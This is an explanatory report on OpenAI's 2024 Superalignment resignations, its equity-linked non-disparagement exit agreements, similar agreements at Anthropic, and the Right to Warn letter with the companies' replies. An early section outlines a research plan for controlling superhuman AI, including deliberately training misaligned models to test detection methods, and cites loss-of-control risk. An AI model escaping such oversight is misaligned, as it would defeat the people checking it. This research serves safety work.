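# How outsiders responded to OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and the Right to Warn letter

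## What happened at OpenAI in May and June 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. The company dissolved the team the same week. Reporters then revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn open letter, asking the companies to let staff speak about the technology's risks. Over the next two and a half years journalists, lawyers, legislators, regulators and AI safety researchers outside the companies tried to act on these disclosures.

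### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's declared mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all humanity. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, explained that the company uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. A superintelligence would be more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody at the company yet knew how to control it.

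The technical problem is supervision. "Aligning" an AI system means trying to make it follow human intent. Researchers' main tool for this in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. That works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. People would often be unable to do so for a system much smarter than any human, so OpenAI expected the method to fail on the systems where it would matter most.

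The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The researchers would first use AI systems to help people judge answers they could not judge alone, and study how far training on tasks people could check carried over to tasks they could not. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour in the resulting model and for signs of trouble in its inner workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. OpenAI gave the effort four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's co-leader put the deadline at mid-2027.

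Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, described the worry about systems that did not yet exist as a race in which companies were making their models more capable and autonomous as fast as they could, and one of them might build something both unsafe and ungovernable before anyone had solved alignment. Many experts rejected the premise. Goldman lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent researchers who thought AGI was decades away and the talk of threats to humanity was overblown. Someone who shared their view could be unconcerned about the loss of the team but might still be bothered by a broken public promise.

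### Two resignations

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. On 14 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, its director of research, would succeed him. The announcement included a warm message from the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever was also warm, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and that he was going to work on something personally meaningful to him. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, took this to suggest that safety was not his reason for leaving.

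Within hours Leike posted two words, "I resigned", and added nothing for three days, until he explained his decision in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He thought far more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring, robustness, alignment and effect on society. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get computing power. Newspapers widely quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he ended by appealing to the colleagues he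 was leaving to change the company's culture themselves.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had fired Altman with Sutskever's vote, but Altman returned within days after the vast majority of employees threatened to quit. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that he never returned to work after that and did not help direct the team. Leike's account is therefore more informative about the team's last months than anything Sutskever wrote when he left.

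Sutskever's grievance came out much later. In 2026, he confirmed in testimony at the trial between Altman and Elon Musk that he had written a 2023 memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). This complaint about honesty and management differs from Leike's, but it bears on safety because a board can hardly supervise the risks its chief executive takes if it cannot trust him.

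Other safety staff had left before them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted at least seven departures since November, including the two leaders.

### How OpenAI dissolved the team

At first the team seemed likely to survive, as The Decoder reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would replace Leike as its head. But on 17 May, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the group. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts to help the company meet its safety goals.

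Kahn's sources said that after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC, in a report that NBC Los Angeles carried, that some were going to several different teams. OpenAI said that the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn's sources and OpenAI could both be right if the company had started moving people before it told the rest that it was disbanding the team. Their accounts don't establish whether the resignations caused the dissolution or whether a reorganisation already under way contributed to the resignations.

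There was a respectable case for spreading safety staff across the company. Google and Meta had done the same with their safety and responsibility staff, and all three firms argued that the work does more good throughout an organisation than in a silo. OpenAI's launch post had also said that many teams would need to contribute. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios summarised the critics' reply that a dedicated team is the surest way to get safety work resources and a say in decisions. Events at OpenAI lend the critics some support, but they also show that a dedicated team is no guarantee. By Leike's account, OpenAI's team lacked resources even though it had two senior leaders and a public budget.

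As it reorganised, OpenAI also changed what it said it would emphasise. On 18 May Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him, said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn read this as putting much more weight on testing models already in development than on theoretical work on making later, more powerful ones safe. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team solely to work on those later models, and the team's launch post described the safety of current products as other people's work.

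Some of the research continued. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He also said that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left. Schulman was among those who had gone. The count is an estimate by a former employee who had lost faith in the company, but Goldman's article names eight researchers who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than as a walkout.

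### From the resignations to the letter

On the day Leike explained why he had resigned, a second story broke about the documents OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. Coverage of the two stories then merged.

- 14 May 2024: OpenAI announces Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigns within hours. (Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates Leike's post to 15 May.)
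- 17 May: Leike publishes his criticisms and Bloomberg reports the end of the team. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reveals exit agreements that forbid former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, on pain of losing equity they have already earned.
- 18 May: Altman apologises on X and writes that he had not known about the threat to equity. A running log on the forum LessWrong, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, preserves his post.
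- 22 May: Vox obtains company documents which, as Gizmodo noted, suggest that Altman did know.
- 23 May: OpenAI tells former employees that it will not cancel their equity and releases most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).
- 28 May: OpenAI announces a Safety and Security Committee, which has 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board. In the same post, Fortune (2024) reported, the company says that it is training its next frontier model.
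- 4 June: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask AI companies to adopt four principles that would protect employees who raise concerns about risk.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

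### The legal and employment terms

Much of what followed involved confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses. A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to disclose a company's non-public information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even with information that is true or already public. A former OpenAI researcher bound by such a clause could not publicly repeat Leike's remark about shiny products, even though newspapers had reported it.

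Kokotajlo's case shows how non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements differ. When he left in April 2024, he refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, so he was free to tell Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. But he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, and The Decoder noted that he still could not say everything he knew. Confidentiality agreements are standard at many technology companies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's staff were upset instead by the prospect of tying a ban on criticism to their shares.

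Those shares were vested equity, meaning a stake in a company's value that an employee has already earned. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two has earned half of it. OpenAI was growing so fast that the sums could be very large. Kokotajlo said that by refusing to sign, he had given up a stake equal to at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, such as an engineer who tells a regulator that her employer skipped a promised safety test. Retaliation is any harm an employer inflicts on someone for reporting a concern, such as dismissal or loss of pay. Fear of retaliation was plain at OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Kahn's sources there would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both,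 and all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names.

At-will employment, the normal arrangement in the United States, makes that fear reasonable. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason not barred by law or contract. A manager may dismiss a researcher for saying that a model is not ready for release, unless a statute protects that kind of report. The letter's signatories argued that existing statutes mostly did not protect such reports, because ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

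### Why insiders mattered

A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, knows far more about it than anyone else. Hilton and colleagues wrote that companies have non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. In mid-2024, they wrote, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share any of it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

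The Superalignment team's story supports them. OpenAI had publicly announced the team and its budget, but outsiders could not check whether the team received the computing power. The public learned of the shortage because Leike disclosed it when he resigned and half a dozen people then talked to Kahn. But insiders are imperfect witnesses, because they see only part of a company and some leave angry. One of Kahn's sources disagreed with the others about when the trouble over computing power had started. The letter described no particular incident or model, so readers learned that employees were worried but very little about what they had seen. Platformer raised this omission in the headline of its article, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

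Outsiders tried to learn more or to make it safer for insiders to talk. Journalists published leaked documents and anonymous accounts. Lawyers and whistleblower groups advised insiders and helped them take complaints to federal regulators. Members of Congress questioned OpenAI and drafted legislation, and state and European lawmakers also worked on protections for insiders. Campaigners pressed the companies to publish their internal rules for reporting concerns. Third-party evaluators, which test models or review safety practices from outside the companies, began to compare what the companies devoted to safety. The AI safety community, which had sent many of its people to work at OpenAI, argued over whether to keep doing so.

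## How the exit agreements worked and how exposure undid them

Journalists got the quickest result of all the outsiders who took up the disclosures. OpenAI began releasing former staff from the ban on criticizing the company six days after Vox first reported it. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to accept such a ban since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The threat to their equity dated from 2019. Hardly anyone except the signers knew about these terms before Vox's report.

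### Vested units with a condition attached

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company. Vox reported that this equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn, and that employees saw vested equity much like salary already in the bank. But the agreements granting the units required anyone who left with vested units to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days or lose the units. OpenAI (2024) repeated this condition in its letter to people who resigned.

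A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. An employee who noticed the condition when joining could reasonably expect to give up something like a claim for an unpaid bonus. OpenAI provided the release only when the employee left, and it contained much more than a promise not to sue.

The holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI other powers over the same units. Vox found clauses that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and choose who could take part in tender offers. A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash, and OpenAI's staff had to wait for one to sell theirs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) noted that one in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion. A former employee whom OpenAI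 excluded from these sales might own units worth millions on paper but be unable to turn them into cash.

These founding documents date from 10 April 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which has the same date, opens with a notice that the duty to develop safe AGI for all of humanity comes before any obligation to make a profit. A source close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put the mission first had instead created several ways to punish departing critics.

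### What a leaver signed

The release ran to 20 numbered paragraphs. These did most of the work:

- **Payment (paragraph 1).** In return for signing, the employee kept the units that had already vested. The release offered nothing else.
- **Claims (paragraph 6).** The employee gave up all legal claims against OpenAI that the law allows a person to give up, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.
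- **Secrecy (paragraph 10).** The employee promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". The exceptions were a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and the employee was liable if any of them talked.
- **Non-disparagement (paragraph 14).** The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The paragraph had no end date and no exception for true statements.
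- **Penalties (paragraph 11).** An employee who broke these promises owed OpenAI all the damages it suffered, and OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.
- **Disputes (paragraph 20).** Disputes went to an arbitrator in San Francisco, without a judge or jury, and the loser normally paid the winner's lawyers.

Paragraph 5 made one exception, which let a former employee give information to any state or federal agency. The employee still could not collect money from a case the agency brought on their behalf over claims covered by the release. The ban therefore mainly restricted what a person could tell the public, the press or other researchers. Whistleblowers later complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

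OpenAI also rushed departing employees to sign. The resignation letter gave them 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the release expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to study it, OpenAI insisted on seven days in an email. Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI's representative replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

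Most departing employees signed the exit agreement. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his units but told him he could not sell them in future tender offers.

### Why the secrecy mattered

A non-disparagement agreement does less damage when everyone knows about it, because people can discount the silence of anyone who signed it. Former OpenAI employees who had signed one could not acknowledge having done so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious complaints.

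The secrecy also protected the agreement itself, because someone about to resign could not learn from former colleagues what was coming or whether anyone had successfully refused. New employers could not find out about the promise either, which mattered because some former OpenAI staff had moved into jobs judging AI companies. The post's list of people who might have signed included senior staff at the US and British government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Readers of their work would want to know if they had promised never to criticise OpenAI.

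It is less clear how much the clause changed what people said. A former employee who had moved to METR, another testing organisation, wrote under the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought there was stronger pressure from confidentiality agreements, which covered anything a person had seen inside the company, and from a lab's ability to make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators without any contract. Jacob Hilton, who had signed both the release and the Right to Warn letter, argued that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had enforced one of these agreements. He concluded that their main effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and that some people may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

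### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo had said that his equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In a LessWrong thread started by a user called simeon_c, he explained that for every $85 he was giving up, the family had $15 left. TIME put the equity at about $2 million, which would make the household worth roughly $2.35 million with the equity and $350,000 without it. The 85 percent and $2 million figures are both estimates, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure how to value the stake.

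Signing would have cost him no money, but it would have barred him from criticising OpenAI for the rest of his life and from telling anyone about that restriction. He would have kept the $2 million only if he complied, since a breach allowed the company to take back the units and sue him for damages. Refusing put the whole stake at risk but added no obligations beyond the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, which bound him either way.

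He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reimburse him for some of the money he gave up, to reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another user thought a lawsuit would be a better use of the funds, because a ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would free every former employee, including those who would never hear about a compensation scheme.

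One commenter in the thread assumed that Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which people normally lose when they quit. The commenter later added a correction after learning that OpenAI's terms were harsh enough to threaten vested equity. The arrangement was so unusual that even a well-informed reader could mistake an accurate account of it for an error.

OpenAI's promise on 23 May not to cancel vested units covered people who had refused to sign, but Kokotajlo could not have known in April that OpenAI would make it.

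### What Vox established and what Altman said

Piper (2024) based her 17 May report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on the exit agreement, which she had seen. After publication, OpenAI sent her a statement saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked the company whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

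The next day, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised for it, but wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee who was worried could contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

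Piper's second article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They carried the signatures of several executives:

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Resignation letter with the 60-day condition | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Release with the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Founding documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman |

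Altman signed documents giving the company the power to take back vested equity 13 months before he apologised for not knowing about it. He may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers and these were long, but he had the chance to. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed stated the condition in a single plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress caused and promised to do better, but did not answer the question.

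OpenAI fairly points out that it never took anyone's vested equity, and Vox did not report a case in which it had. But a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it. And when OpenAI told the former employee who had hired a lawyer that he could not join future tender offers, it made his units close to worthless to him without cancelling any.

### What OpenAI changed and what stayed in force

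On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. The message, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles carried, together with the company's public statements, settled some things and left others alone:

| Term | Position after 23 May 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Cancelling vested units | OpenAI promised not to, whether or not the person had signed |
| Non-disparagement clause for future leavers | OpenAI removed it from the standard paperwork |
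| Existing one-way bans on criticism | OpenAI released former staff from them |
| Existing mutual bans, in which each side promises not to criticise the other | Still in force |
| Bans on soliciting OpenAI's staff or business contacts | OpenAI said it would not enforce them |
| Confidentiality agreements | Still in force |
| Company control over who may sell in tender offers | No commitment to give it up |

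The main exception to the release was the mutual agreements, which appear to have covered some of the people with the most to tell. Piper later wrote on LessWrong that Sutskever had one, and that the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, probably did too.

OpenAI sent the releases by email, although paragraph 19 of the original agreement allowed changes only in a signed document. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it lifted the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions but did not mention the rest, including the secrecy clause. OpenAI had said publicly that its former staff were free to speak, so it would surely have struggled to sue one of them for doing so. Still, a cautious person with millions of dollars in unsold units might have wanted a firmer release.

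Tender offers were the larger gap. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That covered people who joined a competitor but did not clearly cover those who criticised the company or refused to sign something, and Piper asked OpenAI to commit to letting them sell too. Two years later, former employees still depended on OpenAI for the chance to sell. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) spoke to a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company and was "stressing about what's going to happen" to vested equity that made up a huge proportion of his net worth and that he could not yet sell.

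### A public list of who was free to speak

Outsiders could not tell which former employees OpenAI had released from the agreement, and those still bound by it were forbidden to discuss the matter. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which appeared around the end of May, tried to get round this with an idea borrowed from privacy campaigners. Some internet companies publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. If such an order comes, the company deletes the statement, and its users can infer what happened. The post listed former OpenAI staff and invited anyone free of the agreement to say so. As more people did, the silence of the others would become stronger evidence that they were still bound.

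The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, found only five who had publicly reported being released, and suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Piper disagreed in the comments. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them told her afterwards that they were free. She knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could be released if they asked.

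Piper had the better evidence. The count of five included only people who had chosen to speak publicly, so it was a poor guide to how many could. One commenter's experience helps explain the difference. The commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, got an email lifting the ban on criticism but realised that the secrecy clause still seemed to forbid mentioning that the ban had existed. The commenter wrote back to ask for permission to talk about it, and the company agreed. Others may have kept quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as wanting to avoid controversy.

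The list of concerns prompted several people in policy and testing jobs to say that they had never signed the agreement, and the authors removed their names. It also started an argument about whether taking such a job without disclosing the agreement was a breach of trust. One commenter thought it unfair to accuse individuals without clear evidence that the clause had influenced their decisions or public statements. Another replied that such evidence would be very hard to get, because the effect of the clause would be criticism that people kept to themselves.

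### Anthropic's agreements

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He cited private information that he could not share. Several current and former employees of Anthropic, which had a reputation as the more safety-minded company, replied that they had never seen such an agreement.

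Within days Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But it had routinely put such terms in severance agreements, which pay departing employees in return for certain promises, and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that it would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern, and that everyone who had signed was now free to say they had.

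McCandlish also wrote that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of clearly forbade it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had spent six months at Anthropic and left in 2022, published the wording of his own agreement, which required him to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. McCandlish then clarified that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and said the company would continue to honour mutual ones.

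Nanda's agreement was much milder than OpenAI's. He received a cash payment for signing and had no equity to lose. The agreement barred both sides from criticizing each other, with exceptions for whistleblowing protected by British law and for reports to the police and regulators. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. When he asked the company to release him from both the ban and the secrecy, it did. Even so, he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak when he signed. A secret promise of silence would have misled an outsider trying to judge Anthropic in 2023 just as much whether the company had obtained it with a payment or a threat.

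After the clauses were removed, employees with shares still had a financial reason not to criticize their company, since damaging its reputation could also reduce their own savings. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and warned publicly about the danger of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

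### Why OpenAI gave way within days

Altman and Kwon both said the company was already fixing the problem when Vox reported it. That may be true of the paperwork for future departures. But the emails insisting on a signature within seven days were sent that same spring, and Altman at first invited former staff to contact him individually. Five days later, after a set of documents leaked, the company was writing to them itself. At the very least, the reporting led the company to release former staff generally instead of quietly correcting the paperwork.

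Piper had documents, so OpenAI could not dismiss the story as the grievance of a few former employees. Even people who thought the talk of human extinction was nonsense could see that a company should not threaten to take back pay its staff had already earned.

Current employees had the most immediate reason to care, because they held the same units and would face the same agreements when they left. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May. OpenAI gave Vox its fuller statement that evening. The company's leaders had good reason to take angry staff seriously, since a threatened mass resignation had brought Altman back six months earlier.

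The remedy also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a power that, by its own account, it had never used. Leike's complaint about computing power was harder to press because outsiders had no document showing how much the Superalignment team had received, the company could dispute what it had promised, and honouring the pledge would have meant taking chips away from other work. OpenAI made no comparable concession on computing power.

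## What the Right to Warn letter asked for and how companies answered

When the Right to Warn letter appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already given up most of its power to stop former staff from criticising it. But its confidentiality agreements were still in force, and other AI companies had their own. The signatories wanted employees to be able to report dangers to someone outside the company and, as a last resort, to tell the public, even if that meant revealing confidential information.

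### The argument

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. AI companies, governments and other experts have all acknowledged this.
2. The companies know most about these risks, but they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and little duty to share what they know.
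3. Special forms of corporate governance aren't enough to change this.
4. Without effective government oversight, the public depends largely on employees to hold the companies to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling outsiders, and ordinary whistleblower law doesn't cover risks that are legal.

The companies should therefore promise to let employees speak.

Recent events at OpenAI supported the point about governance. Its non-profit board was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Helen Toner, a member of the board that fired Altman, said in May 2024 that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically just impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working, Verma and Tiku report in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. A board in that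 position needs employees who can speak to it without going through the chief executive.

Lawyers who work with whistleblowers mostly agreed about the gap in the law. But one of them, Stephen Kohn, argued in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that an exception recognised in about 45 states should protect someone with a valid fear of catastrophe.

The argument makes a good case for giving employees someone outside the company to talk to. It doesn't show that they need to be able to speak publicly, which was the part of the letter critics objected to most.

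### Who signed

| | Named | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked there, was the only current employee of any of the companies to sign by name. Some newspapers also counted Anthropic among the signers' companies because Nanda had previously worked there. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either employer, and that he signed partly to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

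The three endorsers, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, had all warned about AI before. Their names helped the letter get attention, but they had no inside knowledge of OpenAI. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that the signatories were a small share of everyone who had worked there.

### What the companies would have had to promise

The letter's four principles are fairly abstract. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gave his own reading of them, with examples from an imaginary company called AICorp. He defined a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. Trade secrets are only the confidential information that would help a competitor copy a company's systems.

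| Promise | Information it covers | Who may hear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bans on criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| An anonymous reporting process | Confidential information about a risk | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism | Confidential information about a risk, except trade secrets | Anyone |
| No retaliation for going public | All confidential information about a risk | The public, if other processes have failed or no adequate one exists |

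A company that promised not to ban criticism would not use non-disparagement clauses to block criticism about risk, or interfere with its critics' vested equity. A former engineer could then argue from published facts that the company releases its models too early. The promise would not cover a complaint about pay. The company could also still dismiss a critic, because the promise protects only benefits already earned.

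OpenAI could have made this promise with little further change, because it had dropped most such clauses twelve days earlier. It would still have had to release people from mutual agreements and stop using share sales as leverage. CNBC, which Zvi quotes, reported that in at least two earlier sales OpenAI had let former employees sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

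An anonymous reporting process would have required more work. The signatories wanted it to be "verifiably" anonymous, so that employees would not have to take the company's word that it could not identify them. In Saunders's example of a good process, a report goes at the same time to every member of the company's board, to a regulator if the matter concerns one, and to a technical expert at a government body. In his example of a bad process, the company has a phone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can bury anything embarrassing. Someone who used the process to pass on trade secrets unrelated to any risk, hoping that they would leak, would be abusing it.

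The main drawback for the company would be losing control over who hears about a problem first. It would also have to trust outsiders with its secrets. Saunders suggested that the independent body could keep the details private but say publicly that it had received several reports and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

Saunders read the promise of a "culture of open criticism" as letting employees tell the public a great deal that companies normally keep private, though it sounds the vaguest of the promises and could easily become a slogan. If managers openly said in meetings that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, an employee could report it, since a competitor would learn nothing about how the system works. An employee could not publish the system's code or use the promise to attack her manager over something unrelated. A company that kept the promise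 would have to put up with embarrassment, but Saunders thought it would also benefit, because praise from employees means little if they aren't allowed to criticize the company publicly.

### Going public with confidential information

The letter's most controversial request was a promise not to retaliate against employees who go public. Jacob Hilton illustrated the problem this was meant to solve with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. He thought the framework was well drafted, but he worried that commercial pressure would leave testers too little time to do the work properly. If that happened, an employee could complain only to the company responsible, because telling anyone else would break her confidentiality agreement.

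Under the letter's proposal, an employee whose company has an adequate anonymous process for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body has to use it first. If the company has no such process, she can go to the public straight away. Saunders imagined a policy that gives a company called AICorp 30 days to explain how it will deal with a report. If it doesn't answer in that time, the employee may go to a journalist, revealing as little confidential information as she can, and the company may not punish her. The policy would not protect a colleague who ignored the process and posted an angry message full of technical secrets.

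This gives companies a reason to build the process, because they can protect their secrets by giving employees a better place to take their concerns. Saunders thought that if the process were fair and responsive, nobody would ever need to go public.

Someone has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. Suppose AICorp replies on the 29th day that it has looked into the matter and sees no problem. The employee may think the process has failed, while the company thinks it has worked. The letter offers no way to settle the question. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate against people who claim publicly that a process has failed, so in practice the employee would judge first.

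The promise would also have taken effect at once, because none of the companies had described a reporting process that met the signatories' conditions. If one had adopted the four principles in June 2024, its staff could have gone to the press the same day.

US trade secret law protected much less than the letter asked for. The law firm Troutman (2019) explained that the law already gave immunity to people who disclosed a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The signatories wanted protection for telling the public, and for raising concerns about risks even when no one had broken the law.

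### The companies' answers

OpenAI replied the same day. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also told TechTarget it supported government regulation of AI. It did not publicly accept or reject any of the four principles.

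The hotline and the committee both predated the letter, so OpenAI was offering nothing new. It also did not say that calls to the hotline would reach a regulator or an independent body, which the signatories wanted. Saunders criticized the committee, telling TIME that Altman felt the need to sit personally on every group that might oversee him. OpenAI's new board members, by contrast, had described Altman as "highly forthcoming".

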